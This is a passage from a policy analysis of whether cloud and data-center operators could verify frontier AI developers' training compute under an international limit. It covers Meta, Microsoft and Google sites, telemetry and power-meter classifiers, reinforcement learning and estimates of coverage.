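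How Meta divides its chips is as unclear as how Google divides its own. Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the company's Muse models, competes for them with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Some analysts thought in mid-2025 that those systems used 50–60% of Meta's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had between 33% and 80% at the end of that year. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors only that "a substantial amount" goes to training models.

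The boundary between the two uses is also getting harder to draw. On the same call, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the company had been training a large model on recommendation data and had seen it improve predictably with scale. Meta has also begun using language models to choose ads. In telemetry, a big run of this kind could look much like the training of Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg calls "our first frontier model" in the company's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026). If an agreement exempted advertising, Meta could label a forbidden run as advertising, but without an exemption Meta would be much less likely to sign, because the limit would restrict the business that earns nearly all of its money.

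### Meta as a tenant, and perhaps a landlord

Meta rents computing too. Besides the deals with Google and CoreWeave, it agreed in 2025 to spend $3 billion over five years with the neocloud Nebius, and reportedly $20 billion with Oracle. Epoch AI calculates that the four deals would total $7–8 billion a year if the Oracle deal also lasts six years. At the price Epoch assumes for such contracts, about $1.34 per H100e-hour, that spending would rent 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, slightly less than Prometheus has.

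Those four companies could attest to what Meta does on their machines, or at least to how many it rents. But Meta can choose which work to send them. If it ran its advertising systems on rented chips and trained Muse on chips it owns, the four attestations would be accurate but of little use for checking Muse's training.

In July 2026 Meta also considered renting out computing capacity. Bloomberg reported that the company was building a cloud business to sell its excess capacity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*. Zuckerberg then confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea, according to Dina (2026) in *Zuckerberg*. On July 17 the New York Times reported early talks on a lease to Anthropic worth $10 billion over two years. SiliconANGLE adds that Anthropic had raised the idea in June and wanted an option to cancel early.

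The lease would cost about $416 million a month. At the price Google pays SpaceX per chip, that would cover roughly 50,000 chips, a small part of Meta's fleet. The report did not identify the chips or the site.

Twelve days after the report, Zuckerberg told investors Meta was getting many offers for its computing at a "significant premium" over what it had paid. He thought selling AI services would earn a higher margin, and said it would be foolish to sell all of the computing for short-term profit. Neither Meta nor Anthropic appears to have announced a lease since. Meta may have decided it needed the chips, or the talks may be continuing.

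If the deal went through, Meta, like SpaceX at Colossus, could attest to a rival's work but not to its own.

### Fairwater: one training run in two states

Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has 636 MW of IT power and a computing capacity of 769,000 H100e, almost exactly that of Prometheus. Its sister site is in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away. When Microsoft announced the Atlanta site in November 2025, it said that a dedicated fiber network would join the two so that both could be used for the same training job.

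Distance makes this difficult. Chips in the same building can exchange a message in millionths of a second, but light in a fiber needs more than five thousandths of a second to get from Atlanta to Wisconsin. One common solution is to put a complete copy of the model at each site:

1. Each site trains its copy on a different part of the data and calculates how the model should change.
2. The sites send each other these changes over the long-distance link and average them.
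3. Both sites apply the averaged change, so the two copies are identical again, and the next step begins.

The constant traffic between individual chips stays inside each site, and only the combined changes to the model have to cross the country. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one full exchange sends 2 trillion bytes in each direction, which would take 1.6 seconds on a link carrying 10 trillion bits per second. Engineers can reduce the delay by compressing the changes, exchanging them less often, or sending some of them while the chips are still calculating.

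An attestation about one building could therefore be accurate but misleading. If developers agreed on a limit of 10²⁷ operations per run, a run that used 6 × 10²⁶ in Atlanta and the same number in Wisconsin would exceed the limit by 20%, even though neither site would exceed it alone. Lists of large data centers have the same weakness. Epoch AI generally groups buildings into one data center only if they are less than 10 km apart, so the largest site on its list may not be the largest cluster that could train one model.

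Microsoft is well placed to notice such a run because it operates both sites and the network between them. Large bursts of traffic in both directions, repeated at every training step, would be hard to mistake for ordinary data copying.

### Whose run is it?

Even if Microsoft could see that a large run had taken place, it would still have to identify whose it was, because at least four kinds of work could share the Fairwater machines.

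| Work | Who decides what runs | Microsoft's position as a witness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains a model on machines it rents | OpenAI | A separate company, though an investor in OpenAI |
| Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers | Microsoft | Reporting on itself |
| Microsoft trains its own models | Microsoft | Reporting on itself |
| Microsoft trains an OpenAI model further | Microsoft | Reporting on itself, about a model that began as OpenAI's |

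Epoch AI estimates that the computing Microsoft uses for the second kind of work, running OpenAI's models, could be as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI may have no operational control over those machines, so counting them against OpenAI's limit would be unfair. But Microsoft could also cite this work as an innocent explanation for many busy chips.

This problem is particular to providers that do their own AI work. Suppose Microsoft wanted to help OpenAI exceed a limit. It could train the model under its own name, on machines OpenAI had never rented, and hand it over later. OpenAI's bills and Microsoft's statement of how many chips OpenAI had used would both be correct. If Oracle recorded 300,000 chips at Abilene as its own, an auditor would ask what a company with no frontier model was doing with them. The same entry by Microsoft at Fairwater might not attract attention.

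The companies do not appear to have published how they divide the Fairwater sites. The scale of Microsoft's own model development is also unclear, and Epoch AI says it knows little about it. An agreement could assign each training run to the company that decides what the machines do, but Microsoft would then have to accept the limit too. If only the five leading developers signed, the agreement would not cover runs that Microsoft carried out for itself.

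### Could one division vouch for another?

Google could try to make its reports on itself more credible by separating the people who write them from the people who train Gemini. DeepMind would request chips from Google Cloud through the same booking system that outside customers use. Cloud's managers would sign a statement of what DeepMind had used, and an outside auditor would check it.

Investors already rely on what companies report about themselves. Alphabet publishes Google Cloud's revenue and profit separately, so its accountants must already divide the cost of data centers among divisions. Outside auditors examine the accounts, and executives who knowingly falsify them risk prosecution. Google Cloud, like AWS, also has a reputation to protect, and hiding a large training run would take the cooperation of many people in several departments, any of whom might reveal it.

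But DeepMind and Google Cloud have the same shareholders and ultimately the same chief executive, so a Cloud manager who exposed a violation by DeepMind would be damaging their own employer. DeepMind also gets no real bill for using Google's chips, because Alphabet is in effect paying itself. If someone records the hours under advertising instead of Gemini, the company as a whole neither gains nor loses money, whereas Oracle and OpenAI would each have a reason to dispute a wrong invoice.

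Financial auditors might not notice a misreported training run, because even a big one is a small sum for Alphabet. A run on 100,000 H100e for 90 days takes 216 million H100e-hours. Epoch AI puts Google's cost at under $1 per H100e-hour, so the run would cost less than $216 million, or about 1.3% of "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025. Financial auditors check that investors have not been misled, and could reasonably let an error of that size pass. To detect it, auditors would have to count chips and hours instead of dollars, and check the booking system's records against the buildings' electricity readings. Google would also supply those readings, unless the auditors could take their own.

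Internal separation would probably work best against a violation that Alphabet's leaders did not want. If a DeepMind team exceeded its allowance to meet a deadline, Cloud's staff would see the extra chips and could stop the run. Rivals are more likely to worry about a run that the leaders had approved, and separation adds little protection against that beyond the chance that an employee reports it.

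Microsoft could set up the same arrangement, since it also has a large cloud business that bills outside customers. Meta would find it harder because it has had no cloud division to hold the records. If Meta started renting out its machines, it would have to build a system to measure and bill each customer's use, which it could then apply to its own lab.

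## What an operator can measure when one customer controls the machines

An operator can attest only to what it has measured. A developer that rents a whole cluster can bargain to limit what the operator measures inside the machines, so the operator may learn less from them than it would in a shared cluster. But the developer also has the building to itself, so the operator may learn more from the electricity meter and the cooling system, which show the effects of that developer's work alone.

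### From the power supply to the code

In an ordinary cloud, the provider runs a hypervisor beneath each customer's virtual machine, but bare metal has no hypervisor layer. A provider can rent out a dedicated campus as virtual machines or as bare metal.

The table shows what an operator can see in each arrangement. D marks what providers or researchers have documented, and I marks an inference. In an owned cluster, the operator is the developer and can see everything, so the last column shows what anyone else could see.

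| Layer | Virtual machine | Bare metal | Dedicated campus | Owned cluster (outsiders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building power | Yes, mixed with other customers' use (D) | Yes, mixed with other customers' use (D) | Yes, for one customer (I) | Perhaps, through the utility (I) |
| Cooling | Yes, mixed (I) | Yes, mixed (I) | Yes, for one customer (I) | The equipment, from satellite images (D) |
| Network traffic | Amounts and timing (D) | The same, if the operator runs the network (I) | The same, if the operator runs the network (I) | Nothing (I) |
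| Chip counters | At some providers (D) | Yes, if the customer accepts the operator's monitoring (D) | Depends on the contract (I) | Nothing (I) |
| Operating system | No, only the hypervisor (D) | No (D) | Depends on who administers it (I) | Nothing (I) |
| Code and data | No, by design (D) | No, by design (D) | No, unless the customer agrees (I) | Nothing (I) |

Cooling measurements add little to a good power reading, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They are mainly useful as a check on the power meter. If the cooling system removes far more heat than the metered electricity could produce, the meter is wrong or the site has another source of electricity.

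Heim and colleagues point out that two machines exchanging data over the network are probably working on the same job, even if the operator cannot tell what the job is. Providers also meter data entering and leaving a cluster, which can show whether machines elsewhere worked on it too.

On bare metal, an operator usually reads the chip counters through a program running under the customer's operating system, and the customer can refuse to install it. Many servers also have a separate management controller that may let the operator read power and temperature without the customer's help.

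### Confidential computing

A hypervisor can normally read the memory of the virtual machines it manages. Confidential computing isolates work in hardware for customers who want protection from the provider itself. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia's version works only with a virtual machine that the server's main processor has already shielded from the hypervisor.

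The protection also removes some of the operator's best measurements. Nvidia says an H100 in this mode disables all its performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets about the work. These include the counters that come closest to recording how many operations a chip performed. The operator could still meter the server's electricity and count the data crossing its own network.

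A tenant such as Anthropic at Colossus might still want this protection, though it slows the work somewhat. Nvidia attributes the slowdown in inference on Blackwell chips to encryption, which delays each new piece of work and limits how fast data can reach the chip.

The host computer switches the mode on, so an operator that controls the host can at least record when the mode was in use. A rival could then learn which machines the operator could not observe closely.

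### Compute accounting

An operator can turn its rental records into an upper limit on computation with a simple formula:

computation ≤ number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second under ideal conditions, and utilization is the fraction of that speed the chips actually reach. An operator that has not measured utilization can assume 100%, which gives an upper limit on the operations the customer could have run. Assuming a more realistic value gives only an estimate. Heim and colleagues call both methods theoretical accounting. Empirical accounting uses measurements from the hardware instead.

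Epoch AI estimates that the eight buildings at Abilene have a combined peak speed of 2.02 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second. At an assumed 40% utilization, they would perform about 8.1 × 10²⁰ a second. The table shows how long the site would take to pass 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a training run.

| Assumption | Time to pass 10²⁶ operations | Total in 90 days |
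|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations, 100% utilization | 14 hours | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| 8-bit operations, 40% utilization | 34 hours | 6.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 16-bit operations, 40% utilization | 69 hours | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

The last row is lower because chips typically process 16-bit numbers at half the speed of 8-bit ones. Developers that agreed on a limit would also have to agree on how to count operations in different formats, or the same run could be counted as above or below the limit.

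They would also have to define utilization. The standard "GPU utilization" reading on an Nvidia chip is the share of time the chip was doing anything, so it can show 100% while the chip works at 40% of its peak speed. Oracle's 97.9% figure for its fleet is probably the share rented to customers. Using either number in the formula would give a misleading result.

An operator can use the amount of capacity a customer rented to rule out a large training run, but only if that amount is small. A customer that rented one Abilene building for four days could have performed at most 8.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so it cannot have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations there. For the whole site over a quarter, the limit is so high that it rules out almost no runs.

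The site also runs models for users. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* describes "early training and inference workloads" in the first building, and Oracle (2025) says its cloud lets OpenAI both train and run models. If the developers had agreed on a limit of 10²⁷ operations per run, Abilene would perform that many in about two weeks at 40% utilization. A training run that used 15% of the site's computing over 90 days would take 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which is within the limit, while one that used 20% would take 1.3 × 10²⁷ and exceed it. Oracle's rental records would be the same in both cases.

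Electricity readings can show whether the chips were busy or idle, but they are a poor substitute for counting operations. The energy a chip uses for an operation depends on the number format, the data and where in the chip the data are stored. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that total energy alone puts only a weak limit on how much computation could have been done.

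Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate how fast a customer can compute as well as the total computation. A developer that moved a run from one provider to another might stay under the limit on total computation at each, but each provider would still see a customer with enough chips for a very large run.

### Telling training from inference

Workload classification could supply the missing split between training and inference. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider check a customer's declaration by comparing readings from the customer's workload with those from known jobs on the same hardware, and investigate doubtful cases. They cite software that could distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, but warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator.

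The most extensive recent test is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They took nine standard readings from Nvidia chips once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing to and from the chip. None of these exposes the model or its training data. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Training accounted for 867 runs, inference for 352, and other work, such as scientific computing and video processing, for the rest.

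They then trained a classifier to decide whether a chip was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time, usually from 30 seconds of readings. On undisguised work, it was at least 99.4% accurate even for a chip model absent from its training data.

This accuracy reflects a physical difference between training and inference. Inference only processes data forward, from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each part of the model should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore needs about three times as many operations for the same amount of text.

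Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, in a single machine, and their runs lasted less than three minutes on average. Frontier training may be easier to recognize in some ways. It lasts for weeks and makes thousands of chips repeat the same steps, so an operator can combine far more evidence. In their tests, training on several chips was also easier to detect than training on one.

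But at a large site, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. The classifier mistook about 3% of other work for training. At Abilene, which has about 400,000 chips, that would mean about 12,000 false alarms at any moment if the whole site were running inference. Averaging over many chips would help if the errors were random, but they may not be, because a kind of inference that resembles training on one chip will probably resemble it on every chip that runs it.

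The tests also covered only Nvidia chips and did not include the networks that connect thousands of machines. A provider would need new measurements for Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, which supply much of Anthropic's computing. No one appears to have published a test of such a classifier on a frontier-size cluster.

### Readings from the developer's own machines

The classifier is only as reliable as the readings it receives. Rahman and Tajdari consider a cloud customer that controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. This fits a virtual machine well. On bare metal, the customer also controls the operating system, so the operator would usually be relying on readings that had passed through software controlled by the company it was checking.

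Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold in such cases only if the hardware protects the readings. The chip would have to deliver them by a route an administrator cannot alter, and sign them so that nobody could substitute old or invented values. The machine would also have to verify the monitoring program each time it started.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could reliably report how much computing a training run used. It lists protection against physical tampering by well-funded attackers as an open problem. Kimpson and colleagues write in their study of energy readings that tamper-resistant ways to transmit chip readings do not yet exist.

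An operator can take measurements from outside the machines, where the developer's software cannot alter them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe that senses the current flowing to a chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models the classifier had not seen. But the probe took 10 million samples a second, and fitting one to every chip in a large cluster would take a lot of work.

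### A training run on the electricity meter

A meter for a whole building would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied whether its readings could reveal training. In a large training run, chips across the whole cluster go through the same cycle roughly once a second. They calculate for most of that time, using a lot of power, then exchange results, and power use falls by about 30%. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

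The rhythm is not perfectly steady, because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency then fails. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar that measures the strength of each frequency in short, overlapping recordings and searches for a strong signal whose frequency changes only gradually from one recording to the next.

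With five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs while raising a false alarm in 1% of cases without a large run. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to about a third. A billing meter that records only hourly totals would be useless.

A 1% error rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. The researchers cut the error rate to roughly 0.1% a day by combining the evidence from a full day.

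These results come from simulated data. The simulation of training uses published measurements of its power draw, but the researchers had to build their own model of inference and have not checked it against a real site. Processing a large batch of documents can also produce a regular cycle in power draw, which an operator might mistake for training. Some sites may install batteries to protect the grid from rapid swings in demand, and these could hide training's cycle from a meter on the grid side.

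The method still worked in the simulation when training used only a fifth of the AI power, which is encouraging for a site like Abilene. But it detects a rhythm and doesn't measure the amount of computation, so Oracle might learn that a large run was under way without knowing whether it had passed an agreed limit.

Both research groups also tested deliberate concealment, and found that it usually failed or made training much more expensive, though some attempts succeeded.

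### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

These methods assume that training and inference are different activities. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by practicing tasks, and much of the work is inference:

1. The current model writes many answers to a set of tasks.
2. A program or another model scores the answers.
3. The training software changes the model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers.
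4. The machines that write the answers load the updated model, and the next round begins.

In reinforcement learning, writing the answers often takes most of each round. Measurements cited in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 70%, 85% and over 90%. The paper's own tests, with shorter answers, gave 49% and 58%. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the language model's main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 chip-hours, and the other kinds of training combined took 327. Writing took 81% of each round for the smaller version of the model and 87% for the larger.

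The machines use the same software to write these answers as to serve users. Developers also increasingly write answers and update the model on separate machines simultaneously, as *ReFlow* (2026) describes, so some machines might run only inference throughout training. A classifier would correctly label each of those machines as inference, and an operator that added up the labels would miss most of the machines in the training run.

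The size of the error depends on whether the operator measures chip-hours or operations. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips, 80,000 to generate answers and 20,000 to update the model. If the operator counts only the updating chips as training, it misses 80% of the chip-hours. But it misses only about a quarter of the operations if the model trains once on everything it generates, because training on a piece of text takes about three times as many operations as generating it. According to *SortedRL* (2026), chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so assuming 40% utilization for all 100,000 chips might considerably overstate the run's operations.

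An operator may be able to distinguish reinforcement learning from serving users by the network traffic. When a model serves users, its answers leave the site. In reinforcement learning, most of the text goes to the machines that update the model, and a new version of the model comes back after each round. An operator that saw thousands of inference machines reload their model every few minutes would have good reason to suspect training. But engineers are already shrinking these transfers to save time. One method that Gholipour and colleagues describe works because less than 2% of the model changes in each step.

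Some developers also use idle serving machines for reinforcement learning, so a chip might generate an answer for a user and, a minute later, practice answers for a training run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that rules may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference. An agreement limiting training runs would at least have to specify whether practice answers count toward the limit. If they do, the operator would need to know what the text was for, which chip readings alone do not show.

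### Blind, not looking, or not free to tell

An operator is blind to anything its instruments cannot measure. AWS cannot read Anthropic's code, because the Nitro System prevents it. If OpenAI ran its own machines and network at Milam County, SB Energy would probably see little beyond power and cooling. To see more, an operator in this position would need new equipment or the developer's cooperation.

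In other cases the operator could find out but has no business reason to. Oracle can probably record the traffic between the chips at Abilene, but it may need only brief summaries to keep the service running, and it can soon delete those. Because detailed readings can't be recovered if the operator never took them, the developers would have to settle in advance what each operator must record, how often, and how long it must keep the results. Merely permitting an operator to monitor its tenant would achieve less, since an operator that depends on the tenant's rent may prefer not to know what the tenant is doing.

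An operator may also have the evidence but be unable to share it. For example, a contract or privacy law could require CoreWeave to keep its readings confidential. This is the easiest obstacle to remove, because the developer can consent to disclosure in the lease.

If an operator reported that it had found no large training run, a rival would need to know which of these situations applied to interpret the report. The report should therefore list the instruments the operator used, how often it took readings, and which machines it could not observe. Finding no run at Abilene would be strong evidence if Oracle had recorded the traffic between all the machines there for 90 days, but very weak evidence if it had only monthly electricity totals.

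## How much frontier compute the scheme would reach

Developers rented a larger share of frontier compute in 2025 than the year before, although Colossus and Meta's new campuses make it seem likely that they are moving to their own machines. Such a move would reduce coverage, the share of frontier compute that an independent operator could attest to. The bigger change in 2025 was that more of the compute came in clusters reserved for one customer.

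### More renting, in larger blocks

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. This increase is weak evidence that the scheme would cover more frontier compute, because Google and Meta own about half of that 71% and train on their own chips. Epoch AI is also still revising its estimates. Its *Changelog* (2026) describes an April correction to a double count of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about 5%.

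The developers' own compute use is better evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes xAI, before SpaceX absorbed it, as the only major independent developer that owned most of its computing. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that these two used about 595,000 of the five frontier developers' 1,466,000 H100e (41%) at the end of 2024, and 48% of the total a year later.

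Abilene and New Carlisle both opened during 2025. By December they held 726,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter of all the compute OpenAI and Anthropic used. So the trend is more toward dedicated clusters, which still have an outside operator, than toward ownership.

### Five developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best available estimates of how much compute each developer used in December 2025. The last column adds rough figures from Epoch AI's documentation for how much they rented. All amounts are in thousands of H100e.

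| Developer | Computing used | 90% range | Part with an outside operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | Nearly all |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | None known |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | Nearly all |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | About 91 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | At most about 61 |
| Total | 6,127 | | |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2,933 (1,743 + 1,190) of the 6,127 total, or 48%. Adding what Meta and SpaceXAI rented raises the share to 50%, so the scheme would have reached about half of frontier compute if every outside operator had taken part. The 50% figure may be too high, because Epoch AI's model gives a one-in-four chance that none of Meta's rented capacity was running yet.

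If OpenAI and Anthropic were both at the bottom of their ranges and the other three were at the top of theirs, coverage would be 30%. In the opposite case it would be 64%. All five estimates are unlikely to be that wrong at once. If their errors are independent, the 90% range for coverage is roughly 39% to 56%.

Anthropic's figure is especially doubtful because it rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three quarters of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. If it had 42% as much computing, its total would be about 732,000 H100e and coverage would drop to 44%. New Carlisle and Canton, the Mississippi site that Anthropic probably uses, would then account for 94% of its computing, leaving almost nothing for the chips it rented from Google. The memo's figure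 therefore seems more accurate than the one based on spending.

The estimate for SpaceXAI affects coverage much less. Using the 635,000 in Epoch AI's documentation instead of 615,000 changes coverage by less than half a percentage point.

A scheme limited to the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, would reach less. It would exclude Abilene, which Oracle operated and which had 255,000 H100e in December 2025. That lowers the scheme's reach from 2,933,000 to 2,678,000 H100e, or 44% of the total. This is an upper limit because some of the remaining compute came from CoreWeave and other suppliers.

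CoreWeave's share was probably small. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI was the customer behind 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or about $400 million. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the price Epoch AI assumes for Meta's long contracts, that amount would rent about 136,000 H100e for the quarter. Subtracting this capacity leaves 41% for the three large clouds. OpenAI may have rented less from CoreWeave in December or paid a higher price, either of which would make the reduction smaller.

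### How much is ordinary cloud

The original proposal was for cloud providers that serve many customers through standard services. To estimate how much frontier compute is still of that kind, the table subtracts the sites that seem to be reserved for one developer from everything OpenAI and Anthropic rented at the end of 2025. It uses Epoch AI's estimates for the sites, in thousands of H100e.

| Subtract | Amount | Left | Share of 6,127 |
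|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2,933 | 48% |
| New Carlisle and Abilene | 726 | 2,207 | 36% |
| Project Osmium, a Microsoft site where OpenAI is the only listed user | 150 | 2,057 | 34% |
| Canton | 214 | 1,843 | 30% |
| Fairwater Atlanta and Goodyear, which OpenAI shares with Microsoft | 580 | 1,263 | 21% |

The general cloud therefore supplied at most about 36% of frontier compute. Epoch AI expects its estimates for record-size sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time. The limit would be 32% if New Carlisle and Abilene were both larger than estimated by that factor, and 39% if both were smaller by that factor.

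The true share was probably well below 36%. The last row subtracts too much, because Microsoft used part of those two sites itself. But Epoch AI's list covered only about 26% of the world's AI computing in March 2026, so there are probably more dedicated clusters among the sites missing from it. OpenAI also reportedly rents most of its computing under long contracts. Public information doesn't rule out the possibility that nearly all of the remainder was reserved in the same way.

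The scheme could still use the methods used for the general cloud at some dedicated sites, such as New Carlisle, which AWS runs through its standard service. But much would depend on individually negotiated contracts.

### The five largest sites in late 2026

Because a very large training run needs many well-connected chips, covering the largest sites may matter more than covering every chip. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put the five largest sites at 1,475,000 H100e (Colossus 2), 1,019,000 (Abilene), 818,000 (New Carlisle), 770,000 (Prometheus) and 769,000 (Fairwater Atlanta). The total is 4,851,000 H100e.

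Amazon and Microsoft hold 818 + 769 = 1,587 thousand, or 33%. Adding Oracle brings the total to 2,606 thousand, or 54%. Some of these companies would be better witnesses than others, so the next table adds capacity in order of how clearly an outside operator could attest to it.

| Add | Thousand H100e | Running total | Share of 4,851 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 818 | 818 | 17% |
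| Abilene (Oracle) | 1,019 | 1,837 | 38% |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769 | 2,606 | 54% |
| Colossus 2: 105,000 chips for Anthropic and 110,000 for Google | 544 | 3,150 | 65% |
| Colossus 2: about 220,000 more chips for Anthropic | 556 | 3,706 | 76% |

Microsoft could attest independently only to OpenAI's share of Fairwater Atlanta. Because that share is unpublished, the figure without any of Colossus 2 is a range, from 38% to 54%.

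The Colossus 2 rows count each Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100e. They assume that SpaceX placed Google and all of Anthropic's added capacity at that site, which it has not confirmed. The 220,000 chips in the last row are an estimate based on the rent. If both rows are right, SpaceXAI has only about 375,000 H100e left there for its own models. That seems low, since it was training Grok 5 there in May, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. So the share with an outside operator is more likely to be around 65% than 76%.

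This list also omits Google's own data centers, because Google spreads its chips across many sites. Epoch AI expected 14 Google sites to be running by mid-June 2026, with about 1.8 million H100e in total. The largest, at Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000. If Google linked enough of these sites, it could train on more chips than Colossus 2 has. The count of the five largest sites leaves out this possibility, so it makes coverage look better than it is.

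A single new building can also change the result. In June, Epoch AI expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by QTS, to reach 990,000 H100e by mid-November. It was not among the five largest later in November, so it is presumably late. When it opens at that size, it will replace Fairwater Atlanta in the top five. Leaving Colossus 2 out again, coverage of the five largest would be 56% if an independent company operated the Cedar Rapids machines and 36% if the AI developer using them did. Epoch AI did not name the owner or the user.

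### Chips, training, runs or developers

Coverage of an agreement about training runs would ideally be measured as a share of training compute, but chip counts also include the chips that answer users' questions. Few developers publish how their compute is split between the two uses, though there is enough information for a rough estimate.

OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which also estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference, or about 60% on research. At those shares, the December figures imply about 870,000 H100e for research at OpenAI and 720,000 at Anthropic, or 1.59 million together. DeepMind may have used around 1 million for research, though the evidence is weak. The split at Meta and SpaceXAI is unknown. The scheme would cover 47% of research compute if those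 two companies used half of their computing for research, and 38% if they used all of it.

Attestation would therefore reach a somewhat smaller share of research computing than of computing in general. The research share only approximates the share for training runs, because research also includes thousands of small experiments. In 2024, such experiments took more of OpenAI's research computing than the final training runs did.

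If the main fear is a single enormous run, the most useful measure is the size of the largest run that no outside operator would see. Prometheus, the largest site without a clear outside operator, could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations in 90 days at 40% utilization. It would pass an agreed limit of 10²⁷ in 19 days. Abilene, the largest site with a clear outside operator, has only about a third more capacity. Raising coverage from 48% to 60% by adding more of OpenAI's suppliers would not change the size of the largest unseen run.

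Outside operators could attest to nearly all the computing of two of the five developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The share for Meta and SpaceXAI was at most about a tenth in December 2025, using the central estimates, and for DeepMind it was probably zero. Google has since rented 110,000 chips from SpaceX, but it has not said whether DeepMind uses them.

A regulator tracking the growth of the industry's total computing could use the share of chips the scheme covers and estimate the rest from satellite images. Developers who promise one another restraint need to know about every party, so the coverage of the least-covered developer matters most to them.

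### How a pact can fail at 90% coverage

Suppose five developers agree not to use more than 10²⁷ operations on any one training run. Four of them each rent 900,000 H100e from clouds that take part in the scheme. The fifth, an imaginary developer called Larch, owns and runs 400,000 H100e itself. The clouds could then attest to 3.6 million of the 4 million H100e, so coverage is 90%.

Larch could pass the limit in 37 days by running all its chips at 40% utilization, and no outside operator would have a record of the run. Larch would also know from the attestations that its four rivals were holding back, so it would know how far ahead it could get, which makes cheating more attractive. The other four can work this out before they sign, so they might refuse, or sign and prepare to break the promise themselves.

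Now suppose that each of the five has 800,000 H100e and keeps 80,000 where no outside operator can see them. Coverage is again 90%. But a developer that used only its unobserved chips would need 183 days to pass the limit, five times as long as Larch, and none of the five would have an advantage over the others. The agreement might hold, particularly if the developers renewed it every few months or limited how long a run could last.

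By the same calculation, if each developer had put all its unobserved computing at the end of 2025 into one run at 40% utilization, DeepMind would have needed about 9 days to pass 10²⁷ operations, Meta about 16 and SpaceXAI about 26. This would have required them to switch off their products, but with a quarter of that computing, none would have needed more than four months. If OpenAI's cloud providers had been unable to observe 2% of its computing, passing 10²⁷ operations on that 2% would have taken more than a year.

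High coverage is still useful for agreements with fewer parties. OpenAI and Anthropic could make a promise to each other that outside operators could check almost completely. But the two companies might not want to do so while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI remained free to train.

### What the estimates leave out

The count covers only American developers. Epoch AI started with the largest US companies because it knows that industry better, but would in principle include the leading Chinese labs, according to its *AI Chip Users* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, compared with 72% in the United States.

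China's individual sites are smaller. Epoch AI puts Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100e. Alibaba owns and uses a site at Zhangbei that had about 130,000 in January 2026. As an extreme case, suppose that a tenth of the world's 16 million working H100e at the end of 2025 was in China, that Chinese frontier developers used all of it, and that no independent operator ran any of it. Adding that 1.6 million to the total would lower coverage from 48% to 38%. The true effect is smaller, because many other companies use those chips. Some Chinese developers also rent computing abroad, where an outside operator might be able to report on it.

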